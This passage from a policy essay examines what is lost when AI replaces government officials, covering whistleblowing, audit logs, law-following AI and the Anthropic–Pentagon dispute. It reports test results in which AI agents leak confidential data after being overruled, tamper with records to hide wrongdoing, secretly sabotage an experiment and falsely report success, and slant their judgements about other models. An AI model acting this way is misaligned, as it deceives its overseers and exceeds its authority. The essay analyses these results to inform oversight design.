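The formula assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues share the same bosses and hear the same rumours. In the middle column, the whole office has an even chance of being too frightened to talk. If it is not, each person reports with probability 2 per cent, so the average is still 1 per cent. The chance of a report from 500 people falls by half, because extra people do not help when everyone is frightened. For five people it hardly changes. Replacing officials with AI would reduce the chance of a report by less in an office where fear might keep everybody quiet, though even there 500 people are ten times as likely as five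 to produce one.

Loyalty can also break the assumption, especially in small groups. An agency head could not easily fill 500 career posts with friends, but could choose five loyal engineers. If their loyalty cut *p* to 0.1 per cent, the chance that any of the five would report wrongdoing would be one in 200.

People also encourage one another to speak. After the Ukraine complaint became public, several officials testified to the House even though the White House had told them not to cooperate. The formula therefore understates the value of the first report if other people know enough to confirm it.

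### How often do insiders talk?

The 1 per cent is invented. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate the real figure from three secrets that insiders had exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached one half by the time each secret came out, and used this to calculate the yearly chance that any one person would expose it.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Chance per person per year |
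|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's internet surveillance, revealed by Edward Snowden | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Over four years, the FBI rate comes to about 0.1 per cent, the figure in the last column of the earlier table. At the surveillance rate, even a group of 500 people would have less than a 1 per cent chance of exposing a secret in a presidential term.

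Grimes meant these rates as lower limits. He counted the security agency's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. In the FBI case he counted the whole laboratory, although only 28 agents worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Dividing by 28 instead of 500 gives about 1.7 per cent over four years. That is probably too high, because the laboratory's problems went beyond hair.

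The choice of cases biases the estimate in the other direction, since all three secrets came out. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a philosophical critique, calls the study seriously flawed and points out that it is hard to know how many conspiracies succeed. Grimes accepts that his sample may inflate the rates but thinks his high headcounts outweigh this. Nobody can check, because that would require evidence about secrets that have never come out.

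Critics also found a mathematical error, for which Grimes published a correction. The magazine Little Atoms explained that his formula treated a group that had shrunk from 5,000 people to 2,500 as if it had always had 2,500. The error does not affect groups of constant size, and Little Atoms agreed that it made little difference to his conclusions.

A more serious problem with applying the estimate to government is that exposure requires somebody to listen to the insider. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI laboratory, had written hundreds of letters to his superiors over about five years, and they ignored him. Grimes's rate therefore combines the chance that an insider speaks with the chance that speaking has any effect.

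*p* is not fixed either. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members lose little and gain a lot by leaving it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* applies this idea to Snowden. Tenure and whistleblower laws reduce what people stand to lose by reporting, so they should raise *p*. Snowden, a contractor without tenure, reported anyway and went into exile as a result.

### Giving the secret work to machines

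Replacing officials would reduce the number of people involved in an agency's work, but a leader with something to hide could also remove people only from the work they wanted to hide. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI systems in the executive branch will not disclose wrongdoing by default, because their builders will have to design them to protect government secrets. Officials who understand this may give AI their most controversial work. Employees exposed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and the failed Operation Fast and Furious, in which federal agents let guns reach Mexican traffickers.

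An agency could keep 500 officials for ordinary business and have one AI system and five engineers handle whatever its head wanted to conceal. On the invented figures, the chance that someone would report the secret work would then be 5 per cent rather than 99. The agency would still look well staffed, and counting the posts that AI had replaced would not reveal the problem.

The argument goes too far on one point, because an AI system could protect secrets and still report wrongdoing to someone authorised to hear it. The Ukraine complainant lawfully gave classified information to an inspector, and a system could have a similar route. But its controller would decide whether it gets one, and may be the person it would report. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves ask whether AI could alert Congress automatically.

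They also point out that government AI could act online without revealing whose it is. If such a system broke into a rival politician's email, the victim might not know which agency to suspect, and would then depend even more than usual on someone inside the government to report it.

### Would an AI system report wrongdoing?

AI models sometimes report wrongdoing without being instructed to. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) placed models in fictional organisations as autonomous agents. Each had a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and evidence of wrongdoing was buried in its files.

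Models were much more likely to act on wrongdoing when working autonomously than when serving a human user, whom they usually just told about it. They contacted outside authorities only when the organisation's leaders were clearly implicated and otherwise tended to raise the matter internally, much as a sensible official would.

However, the models also raised false alarms. Some tried to report a company for releasing clean water into the ocean, which the files described as safe, and others objected to sugar in candy. Messages about keeping the clean water "under wraps" made the scenario resemble a story about corporate crime, and Anthropic suspects the models were partly playing the role expected in such a story. Anthropic considers whistleblowing generally inappropriate for current systems, which often have incomplete information and misinterpret it.

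A government handles so many files that even rare false alarms would be a burden. Suppose a system handles a million files, 100 of which contain evidence of wrongdoing. If it reports half of those and one in a thousand of the rest, an inspector will receive 50 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, a model working as an assistant at an AI company found that the company's claims about a product's safety were misleading. Its superiors considered its objections and told it to drop the matter. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted how often the model sent, or tried to send, confidential information outside the company without permission.

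This happened in 9 of the 260 runs, or 3.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 did it three times, six others did it once each, and the remaining six, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, never did. Each model had only 20 runs, so one that never did it could still have a true rate of up to about 16 per cent. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario by trial and error on particular models, so the figures do not rank the models reliably.

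An official's *p* covers years of knowing a secret, while each run covers one simulated episode, so the 3.5 per cent rate can't be compared directly with the lower figures for people. If a model met the same wrongdoing in 100 separate conversations and decided afresh each time, the chance of at least one attempt to report it would be 97 per cent. This is an argument in AI's favour, but it fails if the controller has closed the system's routes to the outside world, because no attempt could then succeed.

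In a related run, Claude Opus 4.5 met that obstacle. The system blocked its email to outside auditors, and the model could read but not post in a channel shared with other companies. It then gave the evidence to Jenny, a junior researcher who was afraid of losing her career, and helped her word a post to look like an ordinary technical question. The information got out because an employee was still there to post it, and an agency that had replaced its junior staff would have lost that route too.

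Developers regard such disclosures as a fault. Lynch and colleagues quote OpenAI's published rules, which forbid a model to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality" and give whistleblowing as an example. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should raise concerns or decline to continue. These rules support the prediction that AI will keep quiet, although developers worry that a model will be wrong about its user, not that it will reveal state secrets. Developers also look for the behaviour in advance to train it away, as Anthropic did for Claude 4 and Sonnet 4.5. *AIs as Whistleblowers* replies that nobody has yet tried to train models to report well.

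For now, the same model can react to the same evidence in opposite ways. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes a model that was improving a company's letter to investors when it found that the main client used the company's product to monitor and target a population. Sometimes the model added a warning to the letter, sometimes it refused to continue, and sometimes it only polished the prose.

People could instead report misconduct by AI systems. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues used a version of the die-roll test in which misreporting a roll could cost a charity money. They tested whether third-party observers could limit the harm and, as their title indicates, concluded that they could. But observers have to be able to see the misconduct, and in a largely automated agency it may be visible only in the system's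 records.

### Could logs replace witnesses?

The best answer to the worry about losing witnesses is that an AI system does not need to report wrongdoing if it records everything and the right people read the record. An agency can store every instruction its AI system receives and every decision the system makes, whereas officials forget, misremember and seldom write down their reasons.

The Ukraine case partly supports this answer. The complaint was mostly second-hand, and the White House's own record of the call showed what Trump had said. But staff had moved that record to a system that few people could open, and Congress knew about the move because an official had described it. Records could replace witnesses only if three conditions held.

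Someone must keep the logs for years, because suspicion can take that long to form. The Tuskegee study continued for 25 years after the availability of penicillin should have ended it. An agency that deleted its logs after two years would have had only the last two years of records to show an investigator. Even logs that included every instruction to the AI would leave out what a minister told an engineer in private conversation.

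**Nobody involved in the wrongdoing must be able to alter the records.** In another test by Lynch and colleagues, the founder of a fictional company had paid himself $35,000 before dividing the remaining money among its investors. He then asked an AI agent to tidy the files. DeepSeek V4 created or changed records in ways that could hide the evidence in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

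A model may also falsify its account of its own work. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled part of an experiment that it objected to, then reported that the run had "COMPLETED successfully". It interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs. In the run that the researchers describe in most detail, it disclosed the interference only when a colleague asked precise questions. An agency's logs would therefore have to come from separate software, with copies sent immediately to someone whom neither the AI system nor the agency head controls.

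Someone outside the chain of command must read the decisions a government system makes. Suppose the system makes five million a year, and 200 of them punish people who attended a protest. An inspector who reads 1,000 decisions chosen at random has a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 200, and reading 10,000 raises the chance to only 33 per cent. The inspector would also have to recognise that the decision was a punishment for protesting. An official who knew about the order to punish protesters could give the inspector a list of the cases.

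An AI system could read all five million, but it would have to recognise wrongdoing and report it truthfully. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges records of a Claude model refusing orders, some related to surveillance of citizens, and asked whether the model had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always no. When the judges were told that a "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse, five Claude models gave the wrong answer between 62 and 86 per cent of the time. Reversing the stated consequence cut Claude Opus 4.8's error rate from 74 to 3 per cent.

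Other developers' models made far fewer errors, but the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to care about. A stricter definition of following instructions reduced the Claude models' errors to between 7 and 23 per cent. The danger for an inspector is that an AI reader may slant its findings according to what it expects people to do with them.

Human readers would also need protection from dismissal, which Atkinson did not have.

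### What the law covers now

American records law is broad enough to cover much of what an AI system does. The Federal Records Act applies to recorded information in any form that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and that is worth keeping as evidence of its decisions. An agency may destroy these records only under a schedule that the Archivist of the United States has approved. An instruction that changes how a system decides claims should count as a record. It is less clear whether the system's intermediate steps do, because the agency first judges what is worth keeping. Enforcement depends largely on the archivist and the attorney general, and the president can dismiss both.

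Whistleblower law protects people. A federal employee may disclose what she reasonably believes to be a violation of law, gross waste, an abuse of authority or a serious danger to the public. She may go to the press unless a statute forbids it or the information is classified. A separate law protects contractors' employees, who would include most engineers at an AI supplier, if they report to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials, but not if they go to a newspaper. Intelligence agencies have their own rules, including the procedure the Ukraine complainant used.

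An AI system is neither an employee nor a contractor's employee. If it reported wrongdoing to an inspector, neither whistleblower law would prohibit the agency head from responding by retraining it or buying a model less likely to report.

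## Can the lost protections be rebuilt in law or in the design of AI?

Congress could close that gap by forbidding agency heads to retrain or replace an AI system because it had refused or reported an order. But the ban would also protect a system that refused lawful orders by mistake, and the government would have to keep it. Any attempt to rebuild tenure's protections in software meets this difficulty. A refusal constrains whoever controls the system only if that person cannot remove it, but a refusal that nobody can remove gives the system's unelected designers a veto over an elected government.

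### The control dilemma

A hypothetical department gives its AI system 1,000 lawful orders and 20 unlawful ones in a year. The system refuses 18 of the unlawful orders and mistakenly refuses 10 of the lawful ones. The effect of those refusals depends on who can override them.

| Who can lift a refusal | Unlawful orders stopped | Lawful orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The department's head, who wants every order carried out | 0 | 0 |
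| Nobody | 18 | 10 |
| An outside body that judges 25 of the 28 refusals correctly | 16 | 1 |

In the last row, the outside body lifts nine of the ten mistaken refusals and wrongly lifts two of the other refusals. The body could be a court or an inspector who answers to Congress. It would be of little use if the department's head could dismiss its members. It would also be slow, and people could die because of the delay if one of the ten lawful orders was to intercept a missile.

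Tenure has always worked somewhat like the last row of the table. A superior can get around an official who refuses an order, as Nixon did when he found someone willing to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor. But that takes time, and the official who refused still knows what happened and can tell people. A good substitute for tenure would also let a government override a refusal, but not quickly or in secret. Each proposal therefore has to be judged by who could disable it and who would find out if they did.

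### A proxy for the president

No president can supervise nearly three million employees, so officials settle most questions without asking what the president would want. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that AI could remove this limit. He imagines AI as a "cognitive proxy" that applies the president's preferences at every level of government.

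A developer would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would then have the model check every memo and recommendation against the preferences it had learned. Now and then, White House staff would show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct any he disliked. The model could also produce a presidential opinion on matters that no president has time for, such as wetlands permits or the labelling of organic food.

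Rozenshtein sees an early version in the work of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team of Trump's second term. The team asked federal employees to describe what they had done each week and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. He argues that the same technology could be used to look for dissent. He later said he did not know how far the team had got.

Requiring officials to clear each decision with an AI model could take away much of what tenure protects. They would keep their jobs and their rights of appeal but have little left to decide.

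In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a published conversation with Rozenshtein, the law professor Jack Goldsmith doubts that a model could reliably learn what a president wants. He cites a boat near Venezuela that US forces struck twice. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein guesses that Trump would have ordered it if he had expected no bad publicity. Rozenshtein accepts that Trump's preferences are unstable, but replies that a model acting as the president's proxy would matter most in obscure decisions that no appointee is watching, where it would only have to predict the president's wishes better than the officials who now make those decisions.

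Even so, where a president has no settled preference, somebody must decide what the proxy will treat as the president's preference. The staff who chose its training material would then be making policy in the president's name, perhaps without the president knowing.

Goldsmith also asked what would happen to deliberation, in which officials bring up facts that the president did not know. Rozenshtein said that whether the executive branch still needs it is an empirical question. Goldsmith then asked why any of this would be bad if voters had elected the president and the AI had to obey the law. Rozenshtein answered that nobody is sure how to make AI obey the law, and that people should imagine a president they oppose with the same power. He conceded that the disagreement is ultimately about democracy. Some people think the president best expresses the voters' will, and others think a balance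 between the president, Congress and career officials does.

Goldsmith was very skeptical that the government could build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein agreed that it could not cover the whole executive branch that soon, but thought the government could easily use a model to score every asylum application, and that a president could tune the model to approve more or fewer. Many people might welcome this scoring as a reform, because immigration judges now decide so unevenly.

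### Who decides what a model refuses

For now, AI companies largely decide what their models refuse. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic observes that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed "many hands", such as soldiers and officials, and worries that AI could make those people unnecessary. It wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as one of those people might, even if Anthropic gives the order. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbids using its models for "persecution or mass surveillance".

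These rules show that developers have noticed the problem, but they are weak public safeguards. Each company wrote its own rules and can revise them. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models may not fit it, so a citizen who read the document could not be sure that it described the model used in a government office.

Some developers have given up even this much control. Meta lets anyone download its Llama models, so, as Rozenshtein points out, it could not stop the cost-cutting team from using one. An agency with its own copy can also train it not to refuse.

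### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The Defense Department began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The department later demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its technology.

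Days later he did nearly the opposite. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the ban covered even business unrelated to the military. Within hours of the government's first action, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

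The government had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given it no proper notice or hearing, and had exceeded its powers under the first statute. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that the government's technical case had failed by the August ruling, because it had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could still access its models after delivering them.

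On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. It held that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards.

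Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had told the department that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found that fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. The dissenting judge thought that the second statute also required malicious intent.

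On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department can exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts, but Lin's order blocks the wider ban.

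Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he argued that a department supplied by weapons makers cannot depend on software whose terms forbid weapons development. A ban on weapons development is broader than the two exceptions described in court.

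The appeals court's reasoning makes the control dilemma a legal problem. A refusal trained into a model restrains a government because officials cannot easily remove it. Under the majority's reading, the government may exclude the supplier for that same reason. Congress could protect particular refusals by law. Unless it does, a company that sells to the military has a commercial reason to train its models to refuse less.

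The government's side also has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a tool that missions depend on. Few people would want a missile manufacturer to choose the targets. The argument is weaker where the department decides what is lawful, because outsiders may not learn of a mistaken or dishonest decision until it has harmed people.

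### Making policy by contract

Goodwin and Salem draw a different lesson from the dispute: they worry that one company's resolve, rather than a law, kept the Defense Department from using Claude in autonomous weapons. They argue that once AI makes decisions, policy depends on how an agency configures the system, which is mainly decided when the agency buys it. The government is therefore increasingly making policy through procurement.

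To issue a rule, an agency must normally publish a draft, take public comments and explain its choices, and it relies on career officials to do this work. Political appointees can control a purchase much more easily. An appointee who wanted benefit claims treated more strictly might once have needed a new rule, but might now get the same result by adding a line to the technical specification for an AI system the agency is buying.

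The government also finds it hard to stop using an AI system once it has bought it. Goodwin and Salem point out that Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon have all built Claude into products that agencies use. Programmers have also used Claude to write other software, and nobody can reliably identify that code afterwards. An agency could therefore cancel its contract with Anthropic and still depend on the company.

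The General Services Administration has tried to use contract terms to settle who controls an AI system's refusals. A draft clause it published in March 2026 would require suppliers to license their AI systems for any lawful government purpose, and would bar the systems from refusing tasks because of a supplier's own discretionary policies. The agency invited comments on the draft, so this part of procurement was more open than Goodwin and Salem's account suggests. But each agency using such a clause would still decide, at least at first, what was lawful.

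A system that refused a task because a statute prohibited it would arguably comply with the draft, since a statute is not a supplier's policy. Terms like these would remove refusals based on company policy but leave room for refusals based on law.

Congress could also write the terms itself. In 2018 it barred agencies from buying certain Chinese companies' equipment and services, and the agencies then issued detailed rules. Goodwin and Salem want a similar law that forbids contractors to supply AI systems for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Elected legislators would then make that judgement instead of a company, though a president could veto the bill.

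### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe and co-authors proposed in 2025 that developers should build AI agents to refuse illegal acts even when those acts would benefit their users. They call these agents law-following AI, and contrast them with "AI henchmen" that serve their users even when that means breaking the law. As Hernandez Delgado summarises the plan, the law would place duties directly on an AI system without giving it any rights. In the riskiest settings, which include much of government, an agency could use a system only after someone had certified that it obeyed the law well enough.

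This is the most direct answer to the worry about unelected designers, because a legislature writes the standard that the system enforces. But somebody must still interpret the standard. Hernandez Delgado notes that a system can follow the letter of the law and defeat its purpose. Michigan's fraud software sent notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking, and a literal reading of the law might count that as adequate notice. A system would need moral judgement to recognise why it wasn't, and the legal standard was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

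Government lawyers could also interpret the law to suit a leader. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should reform the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, so that it cannot approve harmful uses of AI through a biased opinion. If an AI system accepted every opinion from that office, a leader would need only one compliant lawyer to get past the system's legal limits. But if the system could reject those opinions, its developers could overrule the government's lawyers through the way they trained it.

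One possible compromise is to adapt the German rules for officials. An AI system that flagged an order as possibly unlawful would carry it out only after a higher official had confirmed it in writing, and would refuse outright only when the act was plainly a crime. This would stop fewer unlawful orders than a firm refusal, but it would leave a document naming the official who confirmed the order.

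Even the best version depends on training that nobody can yet guarantee will work. The agents that Lichkovski and colleagues tested often broke the law on ordinary tasks, and an agent may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. AI that acts on its own judgement can also exceed its authority. In 2026 tests by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so by secretly disabling part of an experiment. A law-following system should therefore be able to stop and give its reasons, but have no power to sabotage a policy it judges unlawful.

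A supplier could disable law-following by retraining the model, and an agency's engineers could weaken it by rewriting the instructions. Outsiders would find out only if the certifier kept comparing the version in use with the one it had approved. Hernandez Delgado finds a precedent in Spanish investment funds and British unit trusts, which need a regulator's approval to operate although they are not legal persons. She suggests that retraining an AI system should trigger a new review.

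She also suggests fining an AI system, with the fines paid from money set aside for the purpose. That may work for a private company's agent, since the company would care about the loss. Fining a government system would mostly move public money from one account to another, so certification would have to provide nearly all of the protection.

The certifier would need to be independent of the president, which *Slaughter* makes harder to arrange inside the executive branch. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could perhaps do the job, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask what new powers it would need to oversee AI. If the law let it inspect systems but not suspend them, a president could ignore its findings, though the change would not go unnoticed.

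### Reports to Congress and the courts

Some protections would not require the AI to refuse anything. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a government system could report abuses to Congress, send committees live updates, or obey subpoenas and court orders automatically.

Reports to a committee would be harder to switch off in secret if the system sent them on a fixed schedule, such as every Friday, because a missing report would alert the committee. If the system contacted the committee only when it found wrongdoing, the committee couldn't tell whether silence meant that all was well or that an engineer had cut the connection. The reports could cover simple things that are hard to explain away, such as how many claims the system refused and whether anyone changed its instructions that week.

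The agency's engineers could still falsify the contents unless the figures came from separate software outside the agency's control, as with the logs. An administration could also classify the figures. And a committee led by the president's party might read that refusals had tripled and do nothing. The Ukraine complaint had an effect because members of the House wanted to pursue it.

An AI system that automatically obeyed courts would help most after a judge had ruled. In the earlier example of a benefits agency that rejected older medical reports, the system would stop doing so on the day of the court's order, but 24,000 people would already have lost their claims. To prevent that, the law would have to delay major changes long enough for someone to challenge them.

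Anyone who could forge a court order could shut down a welfare system or an air defence network. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this worry about fixed limits in military AI, which an enemy might learn to exploit. For civilian agencies, the link would be safer if a court clerk confirmed each order by a separate route. The agency head could still bypass the link to the court by moving work to a system without one, and the court would probably learn of this only from a claimant whose treatment had not changed after the order.

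### Several suppliers or a public system

A government that buys from several companies is less exposed if one fails or withdraws. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) warn in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that a system a government depends on could be used for blackmail, or could disappear if its provider lost interest.

But having several suppliers makes refusals easier to get round. If each of four companies' systems had an independent 60 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order, the chance that all four would refuse would be only 13 per cent. A leader could try them in turn until one complied, without having to tell anyone why the others had lost the work. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, which shows how quickly a replacement can appear, although it does not show that OpenAI would have allowed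 what Anthropic prohibited.

Competition protects refusals only if the government has to use more than one system for the same decision. An agency might require two suppliers' systems to agree before it seized someone's wages, and send disagreements to an official. On the same figures, the chance that both would carry out the unlawful order is 16 per cent. The systems would have to be independent, though, and two products from different companies may both run on Claude. An agency head could also end the arrangement by dropping one supplier, although other bidders and auditors would probably notice unless the contract was secret.

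Goodwin and Salem prefer a public alternative, with career officials designing and building the AI that government needs, above all for national security. A company could then no longer veto a lawful policy or withdraw a model the government relied on. Building a leading model from scratch may be beyond any agency's budget, since Rozenshtein cites an estimate that training clusters could cost more than $100 billion by 2030. An agency could more plausibly adapt a model whose developer lets anyone download it.

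However, a public system would give the government complete control over what its AI refuses. That would suit a president who wanted a proxy at least as well as it would suit a careful legislature. The main protection would be the engineers, who would have to make any change to the system's refusals. Some might object or tell an inspector if they had tenure. But if the president could dismiss them at will, the government would have removed the company's veto without adding another check.

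### Does human approval help?

Staff cuts are undermining governments' usual answer to worries about AI, which is to promise that a person will approve its decisions. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, a technology manager at the Agriculture Department, said that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

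Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back. He would give them as few privileges as possible and let them run without a person involved only on networks that the department monitored continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same conference and favoured keeping people involved. Both men work in information technology, where monitoring can catch an agent that opens the wrong file, but it would be less likely to catch one that misjudged an asylum applicant's honesty.

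There is some good evidence against the claim, often made by critics of human sign-off, that people trust machines too much. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Goodwin and Salem write that research consistently finds that people trust AI's recommendations over human judgement, but they cite none of that research.

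In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whatever its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them wary. So officials do not always defer to machines. But an official with 300 files to approve by the end of the day may not have time to think about each case and disagree, as participants in an experiment can.

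This makes sign-off the easiest of the substitutes to disable. An agency can get much the same effect as abolishing it by doubling the caseload or cutting the staff. A person would still sign every file, so the process would look the same to an outsider.

An inspector could test how well officials check the system's decisions by adding files with known errors to their queue and counting how many of the errors they catch. A low count would show that their approval is a weak safeguard. The inspector would also have to count each kind of error separately, because approvers may catch a wrong date of birth but miss a wrongful accusation. Even attentive approvers need some career independence, since an official who can lose her job for rejecting the system's decisions will soon learn to approve them.

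### Keeping people where the state uses force

A legislature could reserve coercive decisions for tenured officials instead of having people glance at every decision. The reserved decisions would include detaining or deporting someone, seizing wages, and stopping a benefit a family lives on. AI could still collect the evidence and draft the letters.

Having officials handle only coercive decisions would greatly reduce their workload. For example, a hypothetical agency makes five million decisions a year, 100,000 of them coercive, and employs 133 officials who each work 1,500 hours. They would have less than two and a half minutes per decision if they had to approve them all, but about two hours if they handled only the coercive ones.

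Schmitz and Bryson give a reason to employ many such officials even if one AI system could do the job more accurately. They draw on the idea that officials with different moral dispositions correct one another, since one may question an instruction that another would accept. Better information processing cannot replace this variety, and using identical systems everywhere could destroy it. The reserved decisions should therefore go to a group too large for any leader to easily choose all its members.

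These officials could still fail, as many did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where they were not told why a computer model had picked the families they were to investigate. Schmitz and Bryson would require people who work with AI to be able to verify that it functions correctly. An official deciding whether to seize someone's wages would then need to be able to see why the system had picked the case and to open files it had not picked.

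A legislature would also have to decide which actions count as coercion. If the law let only officials stop a benefit, an agency might have its AI delay payments instead, and a family could still be left unable to pay its rent. The law would need to cover long delays as well as formal refusals.

Protection through reserved posts would be harder to disable than the other substitutes. A president could move the posts into Schedule Policy/Career, but only slowly and in public. Leaving them empty would attract less attention. A statute could guard against that by suspending the AI system's authority to prepare seizures or detentions whenever the number of protected officials fell below a fixed level.
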